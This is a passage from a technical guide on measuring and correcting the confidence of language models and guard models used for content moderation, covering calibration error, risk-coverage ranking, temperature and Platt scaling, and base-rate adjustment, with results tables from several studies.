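The repeated calls may be more useful if they use different versions of the prompt, for example with the policy reworded or the answer labels swapped. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, the median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 when a model repeated the same task, but 0.76 when the design changed. A post can get the same answer five times from one prompt and a different answer from another. Varying the prompt exposes this instability, though one badly worded version can create disagreement that has nothing to do with the post. The platform should check each version's accuracy on labelled posts before using its answers.

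### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and these steps have often settled the verdict before the model reaches the answer token. If the last step reads "so this post breaks the rule", the token "1" may have a probability of 0.99 even if another run of the same model would have answered "0".

The platform needs the probability of an answer averaged over all the reasoning the model might produce: P(answer | post) = Σ P(reasoning | post) × P(answer | post, reasoning). A single call provides only the last factor, for one chain of reasoning. Suppose 70% of the chains lead to removal and 30% to leaving the post up, each with a final probability of 0.99 for its answer. Any single call would give a confidence of 0.99, but the averaged probability of removal is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01, or about 0.70. Sampling agreement estimates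 this average because each repeat generates new reasoning. This is also when sampling costs the most, since the platform pays for the reasoning on every repeat.

Reading the token probability after the reasoning can still be useful. Hu tried it on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, and found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the original. But many commercial reasoning models don't provide token probabilities. Hu could read them from gpt-4.1-mini but not from gpt-5.4-mini. Verbalized confidence and sampling are the remaining options for such models, and Kumaran found the same weakness in the verbalized confidence of all four reasoning models tested.

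### Scores from moderation services

A moderation service returns a score for each kind of harm it covers. The score applies to the content, whereas confidence applies to a decision about the content. If a score *s* is a true probability of a violation, the confidence is *s* for a decision to remove the post and 1 − *s* for a decision to leave it up. A hate score of 0.03 therefore means 0.97 confidence in leaving the post up, and a platform that sent its lowest-scoring posts to reviewers would be giving them the easiest ones.

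OpenAI has changed how it describes its moderation scores. Older documentation, quoted in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned developers not to interpret them as probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a model whose scores were calibrated to represent the probability of a violation. OpenAI added on its developer forum that thresholds should work very similarly with later models, but its current guide, *Moderation*, warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration when the model changes.

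OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well the model's scores separate harmful from harmless content in each category, but gives no calibration figures. Even a perfectly calibrated score would only give the probability that content meets OpenAI's definition of a category, which may differ from a platform's own rule. For example, OpenAI's hate category covers disability, but a platform's rule against calls for exclusion may be broader. The model also checks images for only some categories, and returns 0 for the others when it receives an image without text. Software that treats those zeros as certainty that the image is safe would never escalate it for those categories.

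Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, so they do not correspond to the share of toxic comments on a real platform, to severity or to agreement among annotators. The paper rejects two earlier readings of the score. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) says that a score of 0.7 means 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) treated the score as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. For severity, Google Cloud's text moderation can return a separate number.

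The correct probability depends heavily on the base rate, the share of comments that are toxic. Suppose 0.7 is correct when half the comments are toxic. The odds are then 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. If only 3% of comments are toxic, multiplying those odds by 0.03/0.97 gives 0.072, or a probability of about 7%.

Perspective's scores have also changed without notice. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which a later version of the service moved about 10,000 texts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will close after December 31, 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another one. A platform that relies on Perspective needs to score its labelled posts with the replacement service and choose a new threshold from those results, since a score of 0.8 may mean something different there.

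## Testing whether confidence predicts errors

A platform can use labelled posts to test whether low confidence marks the model's mistakes. For each post, it needs the model's confidence in its decision and whether that decision was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks already provide both, yet they found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Platforms therefore have to measure calibration themselves.

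### The measures on ten posts

Suppose a model judges whether ten posts violate a policy, and four of them do. The table lists the posts from the model's most confident decision to its least confident. The last column gives selective risk, which is the model's error rate on the posts it decides if it handles that post and all those above it and people review the rest.

| Post | Correct label | Model's decision | Confidence | Result | Selective risk |
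|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Leave up | 0.96 | right | 0 |
| 2 | Acceptable | Leave up | 0.93 | right | 0 |
| 3 | Violating | Leave up | 0.90 | wrong | 1/3 |
| 4 | Acceptable | Leave up | 0.87 | right | 1/4 |
| 5 | Acceptable | Leave up | 0.84 | right | 1/5 |
| 6 | Violating | Leave up | 0.68 | wrong | 2/6 |
| 7 | Acceptable | Leave up | 0.64 | right | 2/7 |
| 8 | Violating | Remove | 0.60 | right | 2/8 |
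| 9 | Violating | Leave up | 0.56 | wrong | 3/9 |
| 10 | Acceptable | Leave up | 0.52 | right | 3/10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the decisions into bands by confidence. In each band *b*, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right decisions, then weights the gap by the band's share of all *N* decisions:

ECE = Σ (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|

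With one confidence band above 0.75 and one below, the top five posts have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.10. The bottom five have an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.60, so the gap is zero. ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, which looks excellent.

The choice of bands affects the ECE. With bands 0.1 wide, the same ten decisions have an ECE of 0.12. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity among the measure's main weaknesses, along with a statistical bias. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same bands and each band holds a reasonable number of posts.

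Class-conditional ECE applies the same formula separately to the violating posts and the acceptable posts. With the original two bands, it is 0.435 for the violating posts and 0.21 for the acceptable ones. The model is right about only one of the four violating posts, with an average confidence of 0.69, so it is badly overconfident on them. It is right about all six acceptable posts, with an average confidence of 0.79, so it is underconfident on those. The two gaps largely cancel when the posts are pooled, so the overall ECE is only 0.05 even though the model misses three of the four violations.

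Neither kind of ECE measures error ranking. For that, a platform can look at selective risk. If reviewers take the three least confident posts, coverage is 70% and the selective risk is 2/7, or 29%, hardly better than the 30% for all ten. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages selective risk over every possible cut-off:

AURC = (1/*N*) × Σ (errors among the *k* most confident decisions) / *k*, for *k* = 1 to *N*

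The AURC here is 0.229. A random order would give 0.30 on average, the same as the overall error rate, and a perfect order, with the three errors at the bottom, would give 0.065. AURC also falls when a model makes fewer mistakes, so judging the ranking alone requires comparing AURC with the model's error rate. AURC averages over all coverages, including many that a given platform would never use. The platform in the running example automates 95% of its posts, so it should also check the selective risk at 95% coverage.

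### Three signals on the same items

Safety-Flag, the benchmark by Hu that earlier sections have drawn on, applies these measures to many models at once. It takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks:

- BeaverTails: prompts to a chatbot with its responses, covering 14 kinds of harm
- XSTest: harmless prompts that tend to provoke unnecessary refusals, with unsafe counterparts
- Ethics: descriptions of moral and immoral actions
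- WildGuard: prompts that include attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules
- Aegis: user prompts and interactions labelled under a detailed safety taxonomy
- ToxiChat: dialogues containing offensive or harmless messages
- ToxiGen: statements about social groups

Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items to check that the different labelling schemes translate into a single flag/do-not-flag decision. The sample had 25 items from each set except ToxiGen, whose labels came directly from human toxicity scores. Both models agreed closely with the benchmark's labels (kappa of 0.89 and 0.87) but clearly less on Aegis (0.68 and 0.61), where more of the apparent model errors may be disputable labels.

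Six general-purpose models judged every item. Hu found that all six were overconfident, with average confidence of 94% and average accuracy of 74%. The next table compares the three signals that the platform can get from the model. Lower is better in every column, and a random order would give an AURC equal to the error rate.

| Model | Error rate | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbalized | AURC, token probability | AURC, verbalized | AURC, sampling (five answers) |
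|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.197 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.127 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

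For every model, token-probability confidence ranked errors better, while verbalized confidence was better calibrated. Ranking matters more, because a platform can correct overconfidence afterwards by rescaling the scores, for example with temperature scaling, but this doesn't change their order. Token probability is therefore the better choice for a review queue of fixed size, if the model provides it. Verbalized confidence is sometimes only slightly worse. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of 0.006 in AURC is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either figure.

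Sampling agreement was the weakest signal for five of the six models and practically tied with verbalized confidence for OLMo-2-7B. It was only slightly better than a random order (for Gemma, 0.163 against 0.173), probably because the models are overconfident. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99, all five samples will agree roughly 95% of the time, so most posts have perfect agreement and the signal cannot rank them.

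Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found a much larger gap between token probability and verbalized confidence. They tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on nine safety datasets, with the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe items. With reasoning switched off, token probability caught an average of 30.6% of unsafe items, while verbalized confidence caught 10.0%, and none at all on five of the datasets. The two signals ranked the items in broadly similar order, but the model stated too few distinct confidence values to allow such a precise threshold.

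The calibration advantage of verbalized confidence may not extend beyond English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared verbalized confidence with token probability on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Their ECE was about equal in English, but in African languages it was 0.561 for verbalized confidence and 0.429 for token probability. Token probability ranked answers better in both English and African languages. Bachar and colleagues conclude that no single measure of uncertainty is reliable everywhere, and they combine several.

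### Opposite errors and a misleading ECE

The models make very different kinds of errors, which the average error rate doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items in Safety-Flag, including a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B instead missed 54% of the harmful items. Each model's tendency to flag too much or too little stayed the same when Hu repeated runs with different random seeds or dropped any one of the seven benchmarks.

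| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

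OLMo's overall ECE is practically the same as that of Qwen2.5-32B, which made fewer than half as many errors. On harmful items, OLMo was right only 46% of the time with an average confidence of roughly 77%. On harmless items, it was right 90% of the time and, judging from the overall figures, slightly underconfident. These opposite errors partly cancel in the overall ECE, as in the ten-post example. OLMo's overall ECE is 0.127, well below the 0.187 average of its ECEs for the two classes. For the other five models, the overall ECE is close to that average, so there is little cancellation.

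The problem would be worse on a real platform. Overall ECE cannot exceed the average of the two classes' ECEs, weighted by each class's share of posts. If 3% of posts are violations and OLMo behaves as it did on the benchmark, its overall ECE will be at most 0.97 × 0.063 + 0.03 × 0.310, or about 0.07. The model would then look well calibrated on a dashboard even though it misses more than half of all violations.

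### What a review buys

Hu also reports each model's error rate after people take over the least confident 20% of items. The table gives the number of errors the reviewers would see per 1,000 items, calculated from these figures.

| Model | All errors | Errors in the 200 least confident | Errors in 200 chosen at random | Error rate on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 136 | 78 | 27 | 7.3% |
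| Gemma-2-9B | 173 | 72 | 35 | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 205 | 95 | 41 | 13.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 255 | 88 | 51 | 20.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 322 | 90 | 64 | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 464 | 118 | 93 | 43.3% |

Qwen2.5-32B gives the best result. Escalating a fifth of the items to reviewers cuts the error rate of the automated decisions from 13.6% to 7.3%. The 200 escalated items include 78 errors, nearly three times as many as a random sample of the same size would, but the model was already right on the other 122 (61%). With OLMo, the escalated items include only 1.4 times as many errors as a random sample would.

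The share of errors among escalated items also falls quickly as the platform escalates more of them. Of the next 300 items from Qwen2.5-32B, about 36 are errors. This 12% rate is slightly below the model's overall error rate of 13.6%, so reviewers would find about as many errors in 300 items chosen at random from the original 1,000. The half of the items on which the model is most confident still contains about 22 errors.

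The running example assumed that 200 of the 515 errors fall among the 500 posts with the lowest confidence, about eight times as many as chance would give. That now looks optimistic. Errors should be more concentrated in the bottom 5% of posts, which make up the example's review queue, than in the bottom 20%, but nothing in Safety-Flag shows a concentration near eight times. If the true figure were three times, reviewers would see about 77 errors a day and the other 438 would go through automatically.

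### Guard models

Hu ran four guard models on six of the seven sets, leaving out Ethics because guard models are not meant to make everyday moral judgments.

| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
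| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |

All four guard models had fewer false alarms and better calibration than the general models' average. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. On the sets without known overlap, the guard models' expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.13, still lower than the general models' average of 0.205.

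ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails because its policy covers only four types of harm, while BeaverTails has 14. Its AURC was also worse than the general models' average, which would be expected if its confidence refers only to violations of its own policy. A guard model can be correctly certain that a scam contains no hate speech, sexual content, harassment or dangerous instructions. On a platform that bans scams, this counts as a confident mistake, and escalating low-confidence posts won't catch it. A team choosing a guard model should compare its documented categories with the platform's policy before using labeled posts to test it.

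### Whether reasoning first helps

Safety-Flag includes three reference models outside the main comparison: gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-5.4-mini and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a lower ECE than Llama-3.1-8B (0.109 against 0.368) and a lower false alarm rate (17% against 85%), but a higher miss rate (21% against 8%).

Calibration improved mostly because accuracy rose from 54% to 82%. Assuming the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence hardly moved, from about 90% to 92%. The reasoning model was slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B and much better calibrated, but its confidence was worse at ranking correct answers above errors (AURC of 0.121 against 0.096, where lower is better). The reasoning model's results also come from a single run of one model, and the training changed more than whether the model reasons.

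Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for safety classification and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy, but it made the model catch fewer unsafe items at strict thresholds. When the threshold allowed only 1% of safe items to be flagged, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with it. On the platform with 10,000 posts, the model would wrongly flag 97 posts at that threshold. It would catch about 120 of the 300 violations without reasoning and 41 with it.

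To find out why, the team measured the model's answer probabilities at each step of the reasoning. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. Across the test sets, reasoning pushed confidence towards the extremes, so the model was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Telling QwQ-32B to output "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain recovered some of the loss, but the model still did better at this threshold without reasoning.

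These results are compatible because reasoning can raise accuracy, and with it average calibration, while making the remaining errors harder to find. The effect of reasoning also depends on the confidence signal. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probability but improved the calibration of sampling agreement in all 16 comparisons. Token probability was the best-calibrated signal in 13 of the 16 settings without reasoning, but sampling agreement was best in 13 of 16 with it. This fits the earlier point that a single answer reflects only one chain of reasoning. Hu's low ranking of sampling agreement comes from models that answered immediately, so it may not apply to reasoning models.

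More reasoning does not appear to fix poor calibration. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health, and found that larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models on questions designed to trap them, but cautions that the evidence varies with model size. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), prompting reasoning models to think step by step improved neither accuracy nor calibration over a basic prompt. None of these papers studied moderation. A platform whose model has a reasoning setting can test the model on labelled posts at each reasoning level and compare selective risk at the coverage it plans to use.

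### Tests on newer models

Safety-Flag's six main models are small by current standards and mostly date from 2024. The items are in English, and half are harmful. Four of the seven sets consist of chatbot prompts or conversations, which may differ a lot from social media posts. The difference between the calibration and ranking results could look different in the models that platforms use now.

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models in September 2026, including several leading commercial ones. None of the services returned usable token probabilities, so the study used confidence scores from 0 to 100 that the models gave in their output. The table shows the median over 15 labelling tasks, including emotion, misinformation and predicting whether a conversation will turn toxic. The last column is the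 average accuracy over all coverage levels, roughly one minus AURC, so higher is better.

| Model | ECE | Share of items with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy on those items | Area under the accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% | 0.783 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% | 0.796 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% | 0.795 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% | 0.801 |
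| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% | 0.759 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% | 0.708 |

Newer models are not uniformly overconfident. The Claude models had an ECE well below the others, but they did not clearly lead in the last column. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first there, despite an ECE more than three times that of Opus 5. A threshold of 0.9 would send about three quarters of the items to human reviewers with Opus 5 but only 14% with Luna, whose confident answers were wrong more than a third of the time.

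A model's confidence can also be reliable on one task and unreliable on another. Ibrahim and Zaki mainly studied Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 97.5% of the time on figurative language, but only 61% on predicting toxic conversations and 38% on rating empathy. A good result for spam would be weak evidence that the same model's confidence predicts errors on harassment, so each policy needs its own test.

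In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) measured the quality, speed and cost of GPT-6 Sol's and GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions on hate speech, but not the models' confidence. A side experiment did test the confidence of Laya, a small open decision model, by giving GPT-6 Sol the 20% of texts on which Laya was least confident. On comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, this raised the combined score (macro-F1, which gives hateful and other texts equal weight) from 0.696 to 0.721, although Sol alone scored only 0.682. Since Sol was no better than Laya overall, giving it random texts would probably not have helped, so Sol seems to have done better than Laya specifically on the texts where Laya had low confidence. On another set of posts, giving Sol the least confident 20% raised the score from 0.730 to 0.763, but giving Luna the same texts lowered it to 0.714.

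## Correcting overconfidence

All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. A platform can correct this without retraining the model through recalibration, which compares the model's confidence with labelled posts and adjusts it with a formula. Recalibrated confidence can be used as a probability, which a platform needs if it derives its threshold from a cost or a promised error rate. Recalibration usually helps much less when the review queue has a fixed size.

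### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities. The arithmetic is the same as for the temperature setting that makes repeated answers vary, but here the platform applies it to the recorded probability, after the model has decided. For a yes/no decision with confidence *c*:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>), where *d* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

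A confidence of 0.99 gives *d* = ln 99 = 4.60. With a temperature of 5.9, *d*/*T* is 0.78 and the corrected confidence is 0.69. Temperatures above 1 pull confidence towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push it towards 1.

To find *T*, the software tries different values on labelled posts and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty. The usual penalty for a post is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.99 on each of 100 posts and is right on 70. Each of the 30 errors has a penalty of 4.6, because the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.01, and the average penalty is 1.39. A temperature of 5.4 lowers every confidence to 0.70, which cuts the average penalty to 0.61, the minimum for these posts.

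Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the Safety-Flag items and measured ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 random splits.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
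| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 for OLMo and 6.0 for Mistral, with the other models in between.

### Why the queue stays the same

Dividing log-odds by a temperature of 5.9 changes confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 to 0.69, 0.62 and 0.56. Their order stays the same because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the log-odds. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) proves that the verdicts stay the same too. A probability is at least 0.5 exactly when its log-odds are at least zero, and dividing by a positive number cannot change their sign.

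*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that if a correction preserves the order of the confidence scores, the platform can reach exactly the same combinations of coverage and selective risk as before. A platform that reviews the 500 posts with the lowest confidence will therefore review the same 500. Correction cut Mistral's expected calibration error (ECE) sixfold, but reviewers who took its least confident fifth of items would find no more errors than before.

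A platform with a fixed confidence threshold has to adjust it when temperature scaling changes the confidence scores. At a temperature of 5.9, the old threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a new one of 0.59. If the team leaves it at 0.90, the model will decide only posts whose original confidence was above 0.999998, and the rest will go to reviewers.

The review order can change if a platform uses several temperatures and merges the results into one queue. Suppose it uses 5.9 for harassment and 2.7 for spam. A harassment decision at 0.98 becomes 0.66, while a spam decision at 0.90 becomes 0.69, so the harassment decision now goes to review first. The new order is better if both temperatures are right for their policies.

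### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling replaces *d*/*T* with *a* × *d* + *b* and fits *a* and *b* to labelled posts. Temperature scaling is the special case with no shift (*b* = 0), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The shift matters when decisions are wrong more than half the time, because no temperature can lower a confidence below 0.5. In the running example, only 270 of the 755 posts the model flags (36%) violate the policy, so temperature scaling cannot lower the confidence of those flags to 0.36.

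Shen compared the methods on the verbalized confidence of eleven small models answering multiple-choice questions, with 200 labelled questions from each of two datasets. Gemma3-1B was right on about a quarter of the science questions and had an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature lowered this to 0.262, and Platt scaling to 0.030. An older comparison that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites found that temperature scaling matched or beat more complex methods on many networks and datasets. The two results are compatible if the networks in the older comparison were usually right more than half the time.

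Isotonic regression uses the labels to fit a step function that never decreases. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 posts at a confidence of 0.90 but on only 75 of 100 at 0.95. The higher confidence has the lower accuracy, so the method merges the two groups and gives all 200 posts a confidence of 0.775. This often calibrates well, but it creates ties, which are a problem for a review queue. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced an average of about 20 distinct confidence values to about five, and sometimes to one.

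Shen applied Platt scaling to the confidence in the chosen answer, and every fitted slope was positive, so the ranking of questions by confidence did not change. A platform can instead apply it to the probability of a violation. A negative shift lowers confidence in every flag and raises confidence in every decision to leave a post up, which can change both the verdicts and the review queue.

### Adjusting for a new base rate

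Confidence from a balanced test set also needs correcting for the platform's base rate. Bayes' rule gives the formula. If π<sub>0</sub> is the share of violations in the test set and π is the share on the platform, then:

new odds of a violation = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π<sub>0</sub> / (1 − π<sub>0</sub>)]

For a balanced test set, the last bracket equals 1. A flag with a confidence of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying 19 by 0.03/0.97 gives odds of 0.59, or a probability of 0.37. The post is probably acceptable, even though the model was 95% confident that it was not. For a decision to leave a post up, the correction raises a confidence of 0.95 to 0.998. For a removal to have a corrected confidence of 0.90, the model's original confidence must be 0.997.

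Unlike a single temperature, this correction can improve a review queue of fixed size. Suppose the model flags one post with confidence 0.95 and decides to leave another up with confidence 0.70. Without the correction, the second post goes to review first. The correction changes the confidences to 0.37 and 0.987, respectively, so the flagged post goes first.

The base-rate correction assumes that the original probability was right for the test set, so the platform should remove the overconfidence first. For example, if a model with a temperature of 5.9 flags a case at 0.99, temperature scaling lowers the probability to 0.69, and the base-rate correction then lowers it to 0.06. Without temperature scaling, the base-rate correction would give 0.75.

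The correction also requires an accurate base rate. The flag at 0.95 would become 0.16 if 1% of posts were violations and 0.55 if 6% were. The formula adjusts only for the proportions of violating and acceptable posts, so it will be wrong if the platform's acceptable posts are easier or harder to classify than those in the test set. Fitting Platt scaling to the platform's own posts avoids both problems, as long as the labelled sample is random or each post is weighted to account for how it was sampled.

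### Corrections that need no labels

Contextual calibration estimates a model's bias toward each answer by giving the model an input with no content, such as a single space. The software divides the probability of each answer by the probability that answer received for the blank input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 0.755 for a space. Calibration would therefore lower a post's probability of being safe from 0.80 to 0.56.

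The method can overcorrect badly. WildGuard gave a message containing only a space a 0.995 probability of being safe, so the method would lower even a post's 0.99 probability of being safe to 0.33 and flag it. A blank message is safe, so some of what the method removes as bias may be correct judgment.

Batch calibration replaces the blank input with the model's average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled posts. This in effect assumes that the two answers should be about equally common, so it pushes probabilities in the wrong direction where violations are rare. On the example platform, the model flags 7.55% of posts, so its average probability of a violation might be about 0.075. Dividing by the averages would then multiply the odds of a violation by about 12, raising a post's probability from 0.10 to 0.58.

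### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the token-probability confidence of nine guard models. Six of them judged prompts to chatbots, and all nine judged chatbots' responses.

Even the best models were poorly calibrated. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 0.144, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 0.114. Calibration also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 0.044 on a set of plainly harmful prompts and 0.338 on OpenAI's moderation data, while Llama Guard's ranged from 0.090 to 0.681. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules, the six models had an average ECE of about 0.51.

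Calibration also depended on which model had written the text. When Llama Guard classified responses to such attacks, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.105 for responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 for responses from Solar.

The team then tried three corrections. They fitted each temperature on the 450 prompts in XSTest and used it on all the other datasets. The table shows the average ECE on prompts, which resemble social media posts more than responses do because the model judges a single text.

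| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |

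Temperature scaling made little difference. Contextual calibration helped five of the six models slightly but made WildGuard much worse. On the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE almost to zero, but on OpenAI's data, where about a third of the items are harmful, it raised ECE from 0.338 to 0.587. Both results would be expected if the correction made the model flag nearly everything. Batch calibration made all six models worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that the uneven mix of safe and unsafe items in the datasets is the cause.

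For response classification, temperature scaling lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for eight of the nine models, by at most 0.033 each, but raised MD-Judge's from 0.114 to 0.145. Contextual calibration worsened average ECE for seven of the nine.

### Why one temperature worked so much better for Hu

Part of the explanation is probably that Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on the same mix of items, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted them on one dataset and used them on others. A temperature fitted on one dataset can work very badly on another. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions.

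Liu and colleagues tested this explanation in an appendix. For three Llama Guard models, they fitted a new temperature on 100 items from the WildGuardMix training set and measured ECE on the test set.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 2, prompts | 0.268 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.164 |
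| Llama Guard, responses | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.086 |

Fitting on similar data helped, but it cut ECE by only 18% to 30%, compared with more than 60% for every model in Hu's tests. Even on XSTest, where the temperatures should work best, the reduction ranged from 9% for Llama Guard 2 to 54% for Llama Guard, so the choice of data cannot fully explain why the reductions were smaller than Hu's.

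Liu and colleagues may also have stopped their search for a temperature too early, since they considered only values up to 5 and five of Hu's six models needed a higher one. Pinneri and Louizos found a best temperature of exactly 5.0 for four of six guard models, which suggests that their search had a similar limit. Scaling lowered the ECE of one of these four, ShieldGemma 9B, from 0.484 to 0.385. That model was right on 48% of the items, so a high enough temperature would have brought every confidence close to 0.5 and ECE down to about 0.02. The two Granite Guardian models in the same study had best temperatures close to 1. Scaling barely changed the larger model's calibration and made the smaller model's slightly worse.

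A single temperature also adjusts confidence in flags and "safe" verdicts the same way. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, so its flags were right about 93% of the time and its "safe" verdicts only 67%. If both kinds of verdict start at similar confidence, no single temperature can correct both, but Platt scaling on the probability of a violation could.

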